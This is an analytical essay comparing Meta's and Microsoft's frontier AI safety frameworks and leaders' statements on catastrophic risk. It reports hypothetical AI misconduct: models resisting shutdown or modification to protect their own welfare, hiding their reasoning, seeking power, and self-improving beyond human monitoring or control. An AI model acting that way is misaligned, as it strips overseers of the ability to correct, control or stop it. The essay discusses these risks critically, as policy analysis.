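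For weapons and cyberattacks, the risk rises as the attacker needs less skill or can do something newer and more dangerous. Microsoft doesn't define "meaningful" help or explain how it differs from the "some assistance" that scores medium for weapons. It chose descriptions over numbers to stay flexible while the science of testing is young. Only the autonomy definitions include measurements, which are task lengths. A model that can do a few hours' work scores medium.

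Microsoft's high and critical levels also overlap. Its example of a high cyber risk is a model that lets fairly unskilled attackers find chains of previously unknown software flaws. A model is critical if it helps a low-skilled attacker find and exploit major flaws. Many models that fit one description would fit the other. This overlap matters less than it would at Meta, because the two levels differ mainly in how well Microsoft must protect the model from theft.

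Microsoft's procedure is poorly suited to autonomy. A model that refuses to discuss weapons can still be useful for nearly everything else, so refusals can lower its risk rating without ruining the product. But customers would pay for a model that can work alone for several days, and removing that ability would make it much less valuable. After adding safeguards, Microsoft has to ensure that the model's "capabilities are rated low or medium". Taken literally, this would prevent it from deploying any model that can do several days of general work unaided. Microsoft could sensibly rate the risk that remains once it monitors the model and limits what it can access, but the autonomy table doesn't describe that approach.

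### The pause rule

Microsoft states the rule at the end of its passage about retesting a model after adding safeguards. If the company identifies "a risk we cannot sufficiently mitigate", it "will pause development and deployment" until mitigation practices "evolve to meet the risk". It repeated this promise two months later in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), which it voluntarily submitted to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

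Whether Microsoft has to pause depends on the risk that remains after it adds safeguards. If a model scores critical for weapons, but safeguards make it refuse dangerous requests reliably enough to score medium, Microsoft may release it. If another model scores only high for cyberattacks, but testers keep finding easy ways around its safeguards, Microsoft has to pause both development and deployment. Under Meta's 2025 framework, Meta would have had to keep a high-risk model like the second one from the public, but it could have continued developing it.

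Microsoft refers to "a risk" rather than to one of the tracked capabilities, so a danger that isn't on its list could also require a pause if staff discovered it while applying the framework. It is unclear whether Microsoft intended this or worded the sentence loosely.

Meta's 2025 rule was stricter in another respect. Meta promised to pause development as soon as a model appeared to be critical, and to look for safeguards during the pause. Microsoft looks for safeguards first and pauses if they prove inadequate, and its framework doesn't require it to stop training the model in the meantime. Microsoft notes that screening during training "allows for pause, review, and the application of mitigations as appropriate", but this permits an early pause without requiring one.

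Microsoft also leaves several practical questions open. It doesn't define "sufficiently", although the preceding sentence suggests that the risk must come down to low or medium. The executive officers decide whether to deploy a model, but Microsoft doesn't name anyone who must halt its development. It also doesn't say who would decide that mitigation practices had caught up, or promise to announce a pause publicly. Meta's 2026 rule is more exact about resuming work, at least in its explanatory text.

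These gaps may partly explain why *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* praised the two companies for different things. It credited Meta with a clear commitment to put development on hold until it had sufficient controls. It praised Microsoft for its audits and for describing its governance in the most detail. The ratings were published before either company revised its framework, so the praise for Meta's commitment applies to the version that still included the word "Stop".

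### National security and public safety

Microsoft says it wants to prevent threats to "national security" and "at-scale public safety risks", but it does not define either phrase or say how many people a danger would have to affect. The word "catastrophic" does not appear in either version of its framework.

Microsoft's framework covers both potential catastrophes and harm that falls well short of catastrophe. A model would score critical if it made it much easier for an untrained person to make and deliver a biological or nuclear weapon, which almost anyone would consider a potential catastrophe. A model could score high if it helped unskilled attackers disrupt a country's electricity supply for several days, even if the attack killed nobody and left no lasting damage. Meta would be less likely to count such an attack under either version of its rules, because a catastrophic outcome has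 to be devastating on a large scale.

Microsoft's wording is more cautious than Meta's, but its rule is broader. Meta defines a catastrophic outcome partly as one that devastates humanity. A company can promise to pause over a threat to public safety without taking a position on whether AI could cause that kind of devastation.

### What changed in February 2026

The most visible change in the February 2026 version of Microsoft's rules was the addition of two tracked capabilities, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Microsoft defines loss of control as a model's ability to undermine human control so that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut it down once it is deployed. Harmful manipulation is the ability to "strategically distort human behavior or beliefs at scale". Meta has no equivalent of harmful manipulation, although its outcome about mass fraud covers one form of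 it.

Microsoft set no thresholds for either capability. The other three capabilities have tables of risk levels, while these two have short statements that Microsoft is still researching how to test for the danger and how much risk to accept. This seems inconsistent with the main text, where Microsoft says it rates models from low to critical on all its tracked capabilities. The pause rule could still apply, since it covers any risk that Microsoft cannot sufficiently mitigate. But without a test or an acceptable level of risk, staff would have no agreed way to tell when to pause. Meta went further two months later, when it published example tests for loss of control with its second version.

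Microsoft's definition of loss of control also covers only what happens "when deployed". A model could escape human control earlier, while the company is still training it or using it internally. Meta says loss of control may be about equally likely in any type of deployment, including internal use.

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct that would bar its models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). These rules could give testers something to measure, but rules about how models should behave aren't risk thresholds.

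Some other changes make the framework more rigorous. Microsoft now builds risk models, which describe particular attackers, the steps they would have to take and the technical obstacles they would face. These resemble Meta's threat scenarios, though Microsoft doesn't publish them. Internal experts who are independent of the team developing the AI model now decide whether to bring in outside testers. Microsoft also promises to publish important revisions of the framework within 30 days; previously, it promised to publish updates only "where appropriate".

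Other changes loosen the framework. In 2025 Microsoft repeated the deeper capability assessment at least every six months. It now does so only after a deployed model's risk profile changes materially, for example if users become able to train the model further. It still runs the quick screening every six months. Microsoft also now reviews the framework at least every twelve months, instead of every six.

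Two deletions are easier to miss because the change log doesn't list them separately. First, Microsoft removed the footnote that defined frontier capabilities. A model must still show such capabilities before it gets deeper testing, but readers can no longer tell whether matching a competitor is enough. Second, Microsoft removed the 2025 version's sentence about automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning as a possible safeguard. This is surprising because the same update added loss of control, and a model's reasoning is an obvious place to look for signs of deception. Microsoft may still monitor the reasoning.

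Microsoft kept the pause rule word for word. Its transparency report presents the whole update as greater openness and says the changes "do not reflect shifts in operational policy". That is believable for the two new capabilities, which have no thresholds and so require little beyond what Microsoft could already have been doing. It is harder to believe for the six-monthly reassessments, which are no longer a written requirement, unless Microsoft had already stopped making them or still makes them voluntarily.

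### One model under four documents

The differences between the rules are easiest to see when all four versions apply to the same model. Suppose a company has trained a model that finds serious flaws in popular software and writes programs to exploit them. It does in a day what would take a team of experts more than a month, and people with little technical skill can use it. A rival already sells access to an equally capable model, and attackers have found ways around the rival's safeguards.

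Microsoft describes a similar danger in its 2026 transparency report, warning that more capable models could greatly speed up the discovery and exploitation of software flaws. The company says this is why it joined Project Glasswing, an effort to protect the world's software.

**Meta, February 2025.** The model fits one of Meta's threat scenarios almost exactly, since the scenario concerns flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find. But the attack could also happen with the rival's model, so Meta's model does not "uniquely enable" it. The model therefore isn't critical, and Meta has no duty to stop development. Assessors would probably rate it high, so Meta could not release it without safeguards. They might rate it moderate if the control group in their uplift study had the rival's model. Meta could then release it, possibly with open weights.

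It is unclear whether Meta's 2025 framework would apply to a model that only matches the most advanced ones in existence. The framework's introduction covers such models, but its list of terms covers only models that exceed the most advanced ones.

Under Meta's April 2026 rules, the rival's model no longer helps Meta's case. Meta now asks whether the attack would be much cheaper or faster than it could be "absent Frontier AI capabilities", so assessors have to imagine a world in which neither model exists and the attack takes a team of experts over a month. The definition of an uplift study still allows comparison with existing AI models, but this matters little here because Meta's example test for software flaws measures what the model can do alone.

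In that test, the model must write working code that exploits a critical flaw in a popular program. The flaw must be serious enough that an attack could plausibly cause widespread casualties or significant financial loss. A model that succeeds is at least high-risk, so Meta must not deploy it without adequate safeguards.

The model might also be critical. It would probably not meet the "uniquely enable" test, because the rival's model could serve the same purpose. But Meta also rates a model critical if continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to an attack, for example because the model acts on its own while engineers are still building it. Assessors would have to judge how likely that was.

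Meta also has to consider defenders, who could use the same model to find and fix flaws. It promises to study whether the model would help attackers or defenders more, and to consider giving early access to groups such as major software companies. Publishing the weights would be much harder to justify, because attackers could retrain the model to remove its refusals.

Under Microsoft's February 2025 rules, the rival's model could affect the result at two stages. If Microsoft's model only equalled the rival's on the general benchmarks, it might not show "frontier capabilities" as Microsoft defined them, in which case the deeper assessment would not be compulsory. If Microsoft did carry out that assessment, its model would count as critical under the wording of the cyber table, because it helps low-skilled attackers find and exploit major flaws. But assessors must also consider how much the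 model adds to what existing tools, including the rival's model, already make possible. They could reasonably conclude that it adds little and give it a lower score.

Microsoft doesn't say how much weight this factor should have, so two careful assessors could study the same results and disagree about whether the model's risk was critical or medium. Microsoft could deploy a model rated medium under its ordinary rules.

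Microsoft's February 2026 rules keep the same cyber table and allowance for available tools, so the result is much the same. Microsoft softened the wording around the allowance, though. In the 2025 rules, factors outside the model "then inform" its score together with the test results, and in 2026 Microsoft changed this to "may also inform". The new wording might let assessors ignore the rival's model and rely on the tests, but it doesn't require them to.

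| Document | Effect of the rival's model | Likely level before safeguards | If safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, February 2025 | Keeps Meta's model from being critical | High, perhaps moderate | Meta doesn't release a high-risk model but may continue developing it |
| Meta, April 2026 | Almost none | High, perhaps critical | Meta doesn't deploy the model, and halts development only if it is critical |
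| Microsoft, February 2025 | May prevent deeper testing or lower the score | Critical by the wording of the table, but possibly much lower | Microsoft pauses development and deployment |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | May lower the score | The same as in 2025 | The same as in 2025 |

All four documents allow the company to release the model if safeguards work. They differ most when safeguards fail. Microsoft's rule is then the strictest, because the company must stop developing the model as well as keep it from customers. But this rule applies only if Microsoft's assessors recognise the risk, and the rival's model gives them a reason not to. The model is most likely to count as dangerous under Meta's 2026 version, but that version restricts only deployment for a model at the high level.

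The rival's model makes the most difference under Meta's 2025 rule, because without that model Meta would have to stop development if safeguards failed.

The argument for Meta's 2025 test is that withholding a model prevents no attacks if attackers already have an equivalent. The same argument supports Microsoft's allowance. It is strongest when the equivalent is one of the open-weights models, which Microsoft mentions specifically, because anyone may have a copy of the published weights and nobody can recall them all.

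However, the rival in this example sells access to its model and could improve its safeguards or withdraw the product next month. Microsoft's model might then become the best tool available to attackers while keeping the low score it received because of the rival's product. The six-monthly reassessment in the 2025 version would have given Microsoft a regular chance to notice this. Under the 2026 version, Microsoft reassesses a deployed model only when the model's risk profile changes materially, and its examples are all changes to the model or to how users can alter it. A change in what competitors offer could count, but Microsoft doesn't mention it.

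Outsiders would also find it easier to check Meta's reasoning. Meta promises to publish the reasons for each risk rating, along with test results for comparable models. Microsoft promises to publish a model's risk classification and information about the tests behind it, but it does not promise to disclose how much a competitor's product lowered the score.

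## What have the two companies' leaders said about catastrophic risk?

Few leaders of Meta or Microsoft have flatly denied that AI could cause a catastrophe. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025, came closest to doing so. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, attacked doomsday talk in 2017 and still complains about it, but in August 2026 he also described how AI might endanger humanity. Alexandr Wang, who must approve the deployment of Meta's models, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, have both warned that people could lose control of AI.

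Only some of these leaders' statements can fairly be called dismissive, in the sense of treating a risk as not worth guarding against. Someone may think a catastrophe is unlikely or far off and still want precautions, or may reject one precaution and favour another.

### The 2023 statement on extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it.

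Microsoft's signatories included Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Eric Horvitz, the chief scientific officer. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Brad Smith, the president, did not sign. Suleyman signed as head of the start-up Inflection AI, ten months before he joined Microsoft. Scott's signature is the most relevant to Microsoft's framework, because he may well be one of the officers who decide whether to deploy a risky model.

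No senior Meta executive signed. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Reuters that the Center had asked many Meta employees to do so.

Whether an executive signed the statement proves little. It includes no probability estimate or specific proposal for action, so a company's leaders could sign it and keep building larger models. An executive might also refuse to sign because they thought the comparison with nuclear war was overdone. But Meta's absence fits what its leaders were saying at the time.

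Some Meta staff have since signed a similar appeal, in which about 1,337 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. In his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark lists Meta among the companies with senior signatories.

### Mark Zuckerberg

During Zuckerberg's live Facebook broadcast on 23 July 2017, a viewer asked him about Elon Musk, who had told American governors that month that AI threatened the existence of human civilisation. Zuckerberg replied that he didn't understand people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios", and called their attitude "pretty irresponsible". He argued that AI would soon help diagnose diseases and prevent car crashes, and that slowing it down would delay those benefits.

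It is fair to call Zuckerberg's remark a dismissal. He said people should take care over how they build and use technology, but he offered no precaution against the danger Musk had described. He made the remark nine years ago, when Facebook, as Meta was then called, had no framework for catastrophic risks and its AI systems were far weaker than today's.

By 2024 he was treating the subject more seriously, though he was still sceptical. In an April interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said Meta would not release a model openly if its abilities had changed in kind and releasing it seemed irresponsible. In July, two months after Meta signed the Seoul commitments, he published an essay defending open models. He acknowledged that some people worry about models copying themselves or pursuing goals to humanity's detriment, and he referred to "science fiction scenarios". He argued that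 open models should be safer because many people can examine them.

In *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter published on 30 July 2025 while Meta's first framework was in force, Zuckerberg (2025) wrote mostly about the benefits of AI that surpasses human abilities. He didn't dismiss catastrophic risk, but only two sentences deal with safety. In them, he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns, and that Meta would have to be rigorous about reducing the risks and careful about which models it released openly. He then returned to his main theme, that a free society should give people as much power as possible. He wrote at greater length about the danger that AI might become "a force focused on replacing large swaths of society".

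In July 2026 Meta released a video that contrasted the company's plans with a growing "dystopian" narrative about AI, according to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg says AI should empower people, not replace them*. The Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg also wrote in a *Wall Street Journal* opinion article that the defining question was who would have access to superintelligence, rather than whether it would exist.

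#### The essay of August 2026

On 10 August 2026, four months after Meta replaced its first framework, Zuckerberg set out his views in full in *The Future is for Everyone*. He writes that superintelligence will probably bring greater challenges than any technology in living memory, and says, "We should take this very seriously." He then calls it "surprising that the discourse from many developing AI is so filled with doom". Many news reports repeated the words "filled with doom".

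His next sentences show what he means by doom. He doesn't understand why anyone who expects AI to eliminate most jobs "and much of humanity's relevance" would rush to build it. He also objects to the idea that AI is so dangerous that only a few people should control it. He is mainly criticizing rival developers, whom he suspects of using the danger to justify concentrating power. He doesn't deny in this passage that AI could cause mass deaths or escape human control.

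Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) summarised Zuckerberg's essay as an argument that "the most common concerns are overblown". This reasonably describes what he writes about jobs, where he predicts that employment may even grow, but it describes the section headed "Addressing Existential Risk" less accurately. There, he describes the concern that AI might gain enough power to stop serving humanity's interests, or at worst to put humanity "in peril", and he treats this as a problem that needs a solution.

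His solution is a balance of power in which billions of people have AI agents that pursue their own goals and keep one another in check. He argues that no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone, because people want different things and it would have to favour some of them over others. He thinks a person with the only superintelligent lawyer could win cases they deserved to lose, but that courts would be fairer than they are now if everyone had one. Similarly, he argues that one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but that if everybody had one, defenders would use theirs to repair the world's software.

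He thinks the most dangerous scenario is one in which leading developers train powerful models and keep them for themselves, even if they do so in the name of safety.

The argument works better for lawsuits, which have rules, a judge and roughly equal chances for both sides to respond, than for biological weapons. An attacker with a biological weapon needs to succeed only once, while defenders have to detect the disease, develop a treatment and distribute it, so giving both sides the same AI model doesn't necessarily make them equally strong. Zuckerberg partly accepts this. He says society must make sure that defenders always have more power and resources than attackers, and he wants stricter control of dangerous materials and faster approval of new medicines.

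He is less cautious about when to act on biological and chemical risk. He writes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have seldom caused serious harm with them, and that there is little history to judge the danger by. He says developers should keep working to reduce the risk and adjust their strategy if "harmful examples emerge". That is a weak safeguard against a weapon whose first use might start a pandemic, though it would be sensible for most products.

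Zuckerberg also has an unusual view of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. He says most developers use it to enforce one set of values, whereas Meta wants each agent to share its user's goals, within legal and safety limits. He reasons that people won't give an agent sensitive tasks unless they trust it, so if billions of people are using and scrutinising such agents, developers "will have solved alignment". But people can trust a system that doesn't deserve it, and one that behaved well until it had a chance to do otherwise would also pass this test.

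The most worrying part of the essay is about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system does research that makes it more capable, and the improved system then does further research. Zuckerberg says any developer that doesn't let its AI do this on a large scale will fall behind. But he also warns that a self-improving system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity. If it ran on 2% of the world's computing power and nobody else had its methods, it would have the equivalent of 200 units of computing power, against 98 for everyone else combined. Zuckerberg writes that such a system could become "the singular superintelligence we fear".

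Zuckerberg's remedy is for developers to use "the significant majority" of their computing power for people's own goals and only a minority for self-improvement. But as the arithmetic above shows, a small share of the computing power could still outweigh all the rest, unless developers passed on the new methods to the agents that people use. He also says that if a self-improving system shows any sign of harmful behaviour, developers should "coordinate and adjust appropriately". In his view, it is "not inherently harmful" for an AI system to direct its own goals, provided that people as a whole keep more power than it has.

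Zuckerberg also writes in the essay that neither he nor anyone else should be the sole decision-maker on how superintelligence is deployed. He therefore promises that Meta will give its independent board the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release meets them. This would go beyond Meta's April 2026 framework, which gives the board only general oversight of compliance. The decision would still not be fully independent of Zuckerberg, since he acknowledges that Meta is a founder-controlled company.

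Critics didn't think the balance-of-power argument was enough. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, said Meta had chosen a path of "human replacement and disempowerment", as Fortune (2026) reports. He called on governments to bring about a pause.

Zuckerberg's essay describes a route to catastrophe in some detail and says what he would do about it, so it is unfair to call the essay as a whole a dismissal. Critics have good reason to call his remedy inadequate, though, and his complaint about doom still sounds like his 2017 remarks.

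#### The rejection of a coordinated slowdown

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that companies and countries coordinate to slow the development of advanced AI. Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the idea, but Zuckerberg did not. He wrote in a post that each developer is responsible for working at a pace that keeps its models safe and already has reason to do so, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026).

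Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months but Rejects Calls* (2026) quotes more of his reasoning. He wrote that people won't want agents that are "misaligned with them", so a developer that neglects alignment will lose customers, and that developers also face "significant liability" if their models cause harm. He said Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months without asking rivals to do the same. He called outside testing good practice and said he would like more independent evaluators, but he didn't think this required the whole industry to slow down.

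Both incentives are real, but neither is well suited to preventing a catastrophe. Customers will avoid an agent that works against them, but they don have the same reason to avoid one that helps a stranger make a weapon, because that agent is doing what its user wants. The threat of lawsuits is also weaker when the possible damage is far more than the company could pay, because bankruptcy limits its losses.

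Later that month, Zuckerberg made it clearer that he was objecting to a collective slowdown. The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026), a Reuters report of 26 September, says he accepted that AI companies could pause development over safety concerns. He rejected one precaution but accepted another, so it would be wrong to call his position a dismissal.

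### Nick Clegg and Yann LeCun

Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister, was Meta's president of global affairs when the company signed the Seoul commitments. In July 2023, just after Meta released its Llama 2 model, he told BBC radio that the hype had "somewhat run ahead of the technology". He said many of the warnings about humanity's survival concerned superintelligent models that did not yet exist, and that the models Meta was releasing fell far short of that and were in many ways "quite stupid".

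Clegg was dismissing the danger from the models of 2023, and his description of Llama 2 was fair. He left open what a much more capable model might do. The weakness of his argument is that companies need time to prepare for models that don't exist yet, which is why the Seoul commitments include setting thresholds in advance. On 2 January 2025, a month before Meta published its first framework, Clegg announced that he was leaving the company. Joel Kaplan succeeded him.

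LeCun went much further. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both signed the extinction statement. In June 2023 he told the BBC that fears of AI taking over the world were "preposterously ridiculous", and later that month he argued against Bengio in a public debate in Toronto on whether AI research poses an existential threat. When the *Wall Street Journal* asked him in October 2024 whether AI might soon become powerful enough to threaten humanity, he called the idea "complete B.S."

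He based this view partly on the claim that intelligence doesn't produce a wish to dominate. Humans compete for status because they evolved as social animals, he says, and a machine will have no such drive unless someone builds it in. He also thinks that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, cannot reach human-level intelligence because they don't understand the physical world. In his view, more capable systems will therefore need a different design, and engineers can give them goals and limits as they develop it, much as they gradually made jet engines reliable. If somebody builds a harmful system, he expects better systems to defeat it, an idea that resembles Zuckerberg's balance of power.

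LeCun's opponents mostly agree that a machine need not want power for its own sake, but they reply that it might seek power as a means to something else, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off. LeCun and Bengio differ mainly on whether engineers can prevent this. LeCun thinks they can by building in the right limits, while Bengio thinks nobody yet knows how. LeCun's argument about language models looks weaker than it did in 2024, because AI systems have since proved major mathematical theorems and completed long software projects, but none of this shows that a system would try to take control.

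"Dismissal" is a fair description of LeCun's position, at least on the question of AI taking over. He was still Meta's chief AI scientist and its best-known researcher when the company published its first framework in February 2025. Meta promised in it to halt work on critical-risk models while he was calling the fear of a takeover absurd. However, that framework did not list loss of control among its outcomes, and LeCun did not run the group that built the Llama models. In November 2025 he announced that he would leave at the end of the year to start his own company. Meta added loss of control to its framework in April 2026, three months after he left.

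### Alexandr Wang

Wang joined Meta in June 2025, when the company invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, the data company he ran. The 2026 framework gives him, as Chief AI Officer, the final decision on deployment, so his opinion of the danger matters more to how Meta applies its rules than LeCun's did.

He had taken the danger seriously before he came to Meta. In March 2025 he published the paper *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, who had organised the extinction statement, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. They warned that a race to build superintelligence could destabilise relations between states, and proposed that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage any attempt to gain control through AI. The blogger thezvi examined the proposal at length in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*.

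On 22 November 2026 Wang posted an essay on X that started a much wider argument. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had just announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers. Wang credited the proof, which was made with Anthropic's model Claude, partly to "an alien mind that we don't understand", and wrote that building an atomic bomb was "a homework problem" by comparison. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*, quotes his conclusion that models will clearly be intelligent enough "to automate all of AI research". Wang thinks the remaining obstacles are practical knowledge and experimentation rather than intelligence.

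Wang found it hard to imagine that humanity could keep control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, also quotes him as finding it "equally hard" to imagine people controlling a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field. Constraints on the self-improvement process might prevent the first danger, but they might not be enough to keep the resulting system under control. Kanchwala (2026), in *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*, reports the related point that superintelligence could advance research faster than people can understand or monitor.

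He did not predict this. He criticised a "lazy" view among AI developers that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only problem is how to make it safe. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," he wrote, and said what humanity does over the next year will greatly affect the future.

The post received more than eight million views within half a day. Jon Favreau, a former speechwriter for President Obama, said elected officials should do everything possible to stop AI companies from handing control of humanity to machines. Megyn Kelly, a conservative commentator, asked how many more such warnings people would need before they responded.

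Wang replied to Favreau the same weekend. "What I am saying is this path is not inevitable," he wrote, adding that his warning was not unique. Lichtenberg reports that Wang pointed to the Muse delay and Zuckerberg's call for developers to use most of their computing power to serve people. According to Giella, Wang also said that Meta was investing more in safety every day and had "rigorous processes" to make sure each step was safe.

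In his reply, Wang clarified his position without retracting either of his warnings about control. He had already rejected inevitability in the essay. He shifted the emphasis from a danger facing all of humanity to reasons for trusting Meta to handle it, but didn't say what evidence would persuade him to stop developing a model.

Wang's essay sounds very different from Zuckerberg's, but both warn that a self-improving system might gain more power than everyone else combined. Zuckerberg, who wrote first, in August, raised this danger near the end of a long essay about the benefits, while Wang made it his main subject. They may disagree about how well a balance of power would work, since Wang doubts that people could control something so much more capable than themselves.

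By November 2026, the Meta executive most directly responsible for approving models was publicly warning about loss of control.

### Satya Nadella and Brad Smith

Nadella has usually discussed AI risk briefly and in practical terms. In a television interview in February 2023, as Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot, he said that runaway AI would be "a real problem." He advised first using powerful models where people are unquestionably in charge. In June 2023, two weeks after the extinction statement, he told *Wired* that he was much more focused on the benefits of AI. He said the industrial revolution had reached the region where he grew up only much later, and he did not want that to happen again.

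In February 2025, the month Microsoft published its first framework, Nadella gave Dwarkesh Patel a more specific reason for thinking that society would keep AI under control. He expected the law to limit what companies could deploy, because no society would accept a person's excuse that the AI did it. Someone would have to take legal responsibility for a system before it could operate freely. This could plausibly restrain ordinary products, but like Zuckerberg's point about liability, it works only if the harm is small enough for a court to put right afterward and someone can turn the system off.

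Nadella has called the danger real, but in these interviews he has given it a low priority and left the detailed warnings to others.

Smith has discussed precautions for longer. On 25 May 2023, five days before the extinction statement, he published a plan for regulating AI and presented it in Washington. One of its five points was that the law should require "safety brakes" for AI systems that control critical infrastructure, such as electricity grids, water supplies and city traffic. Governments would decide which systems were risky enough to need them. Developers would have to make sure people could slow down or switch off these systems, and operators would have to test them regularly. Smith compared this to the emergency brakes in lifts, school buses and high-speed trains. He repeated the proposal to a US Senate subcommittee that September.

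A safety brake in this sense stops a system that is already in use. It differs from the pause rule in Microsoft's framework, and the two might fail in different ways. An emergency switch on a power grid would help if an AI system made a dangerous mistake, but it would not stop a criminal from using a chatbot to plan a biological attack.

Smith doubted that the most extreme dangers were close, but he did not dismiss them. In November 2023, during the turmoil over Altman's brief removal from OpenAI, he told reporters in London that there was "absolutely no probability" of computers becoming more powerful than people within 12 months. He thought it would take years, if not many decades, but said the time to work on safety was now and again called for brakes. He was right about the 12 months, although "many decades" looks much too long from the end of 2026.

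### Mustafa Suleyman

Suleyman's statements have changed more than those of anyone else at Microsoft. He co-founded DeepMind, the AI company that Google later bought, and in 2023 he published *The Coming Wave*, a book about how hard it would be to contain AI and biotechnology. He signed the extinction statement in May of that year. But in September he told *MIT Technology Review* that talk of existential risk had been "a completely bonkers distraction" from more practical problems such as privacy and bias.

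On its own, that remark is a dismissal, which is hard to reconcile with his signature four months earlier. He may have meant that the subject was taking up too much of the debate, not that the risk was imaginary. He was at Inflection AI when he made the remark, and joined Microsoft as head of its new AI division in March 2024.

On 6 November 2025 Microsoft announced that Mustafa Suleyman would lead a new team to develop "Humanist Superintelligence". According to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025), the company planned to build safer, more human-centred frontier models. In an essay published the same day, Suleyman wrote that nobody he had met had a reassuring answer on how to contain and align a system designed to keep getting smarter than people.

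Suleyman still wanted to move fast. When Fortune (2025) asked him about David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI adviser, who favoured rapid development and less regulation, he said, "David's totally right, we should accelerate." He added that developers should also understand the risks, including autonomous systems.

A month later, Suleyman made his first clear pledge to stop. In an interview that Bloomberg published on 11 December 2025, he said Microsoft would not continue to develop a system with "the potential to run away from us". Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025) also quotes him as saying that this ought to be obvious but was "kind of a novel position in the industry". The position was not strictly new, since Microsoft and fifteen other companies had made a similar promise at Seoul. Suleyman may have meant that few executives spoke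 so directly about loss of control, a risk that Microsoft's own framework did not list until February 2026.

Taken literally, the pledge is broad because it covers any system with "the potential" to escape, whereas Microsoft's framework requires a pause once the company identifies a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. But Suleyman gave no test for the potential to escape, and he didn't say who would decide if engineers disagreed about whether a very capable system had it.

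In September 2026, as the industry argued over Amodei's proposal, Suleyman said it was time for the leading developers to coordinate on safety. He told *Fortune* that this would mean disclosing their models' capabilities to third parties (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief*). His position was closer to Amodei's than Zuckerberg's was.

Anthropic takes seriously the possibility that its models have interests that deserve moral consideration. Suleyman disagrees with the company on this too. He says that AIs are not conscious, and he warned that Anthropic's way of training Claude could make AI impossible to control (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude*). He is concerned that a model that has learned to regard its own welfare as important might resist being changed or switched off. The headline of TechRadar's *Microsoft's AI chief fires shots at Anthropic*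 quotes his warning of a possible "catastrophic threat to human civilization". The following day he appeared on the *Decoder* podcast, in an episode titled *Microsoft AI CEO says AI threats are real* (Patel).

Two months later, he called recursive self-improvement, AI's ability to improve AI, a dangerous capability and said he was "really, really nervous" about it (Abhijith M B, 2026, *Really, really nervous*). Microsoft's framework already tracks this ability under autonomy.

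He made his most recent and bluntest statement in an interview that Axios published on 1 December 2026, saying, "If we can't align it, we should not build it." International Business Times' *Microsoft AI chief* (2026) quotes him as adding that "we should stop entirely", because the goal is to improve human wellbeing. The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026) reports that he was speaking about AI companies in general. Amodei, by contrast, has called stopping or pausing AI "infeasible" and argues for slowing down.

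In December 2025 Suleyman said what Microsoft would do if a system might run away. A year later he spoke more generally about what companies ought to do, and the condition was now a system that developers cannot align. This newer condition might apply sooner, because a model can be poorly aligned without being capable of escape. But no developer can yet prove that a very capable model is aligned, and Suleyman has not said how much confidence would be enough to continue.

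His authority over such a decision is also uncertain. He leads the people who build Microsoft's own models and could presumably tell them to stop, but Microsoft's framework does not explicitly give him the power to order a pause.

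## Do the leaders' statements contradict the documents?

The public statements of Meta's and Microsoft's leaders mostly fit their companies' frameworks, because a person can think a catastrophe unlikely and still plan for it. But Zuckerberg's approach to biological risk is hard to reconcile with Meta's rules, and by late 2026 leaders of both companies were warning about loss of control in stronger terms than their frameworks reflect.

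### The argument for inconsistency

The charge against the companies has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Meta and Microsoft have each promised to halt work on a model if they cannot reduce its most severe risks.
2. A company has reason to make that promise only if it believes one of its models could become that dangerous.
3. Leaders of both companies have dismissed fears of AI catastrophe.
4. The dangers they dismissed are the ones the promises cover.
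5. Those leaders speak for their companies.
6. Therefore each company both believes and denies that its models could become that dangerous, and either the promises or the dismissals are insincere.

Even if all five premises are true, the leaders may still be sincere, because people can honestly hold conflicting beliefs. In *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom*, a critique of Zuckerberg's August 2026 essay, Yank-Jacobs (2026) suggests that Zuckerberg may be covering for his business interests, or may sincerely hold confused values.

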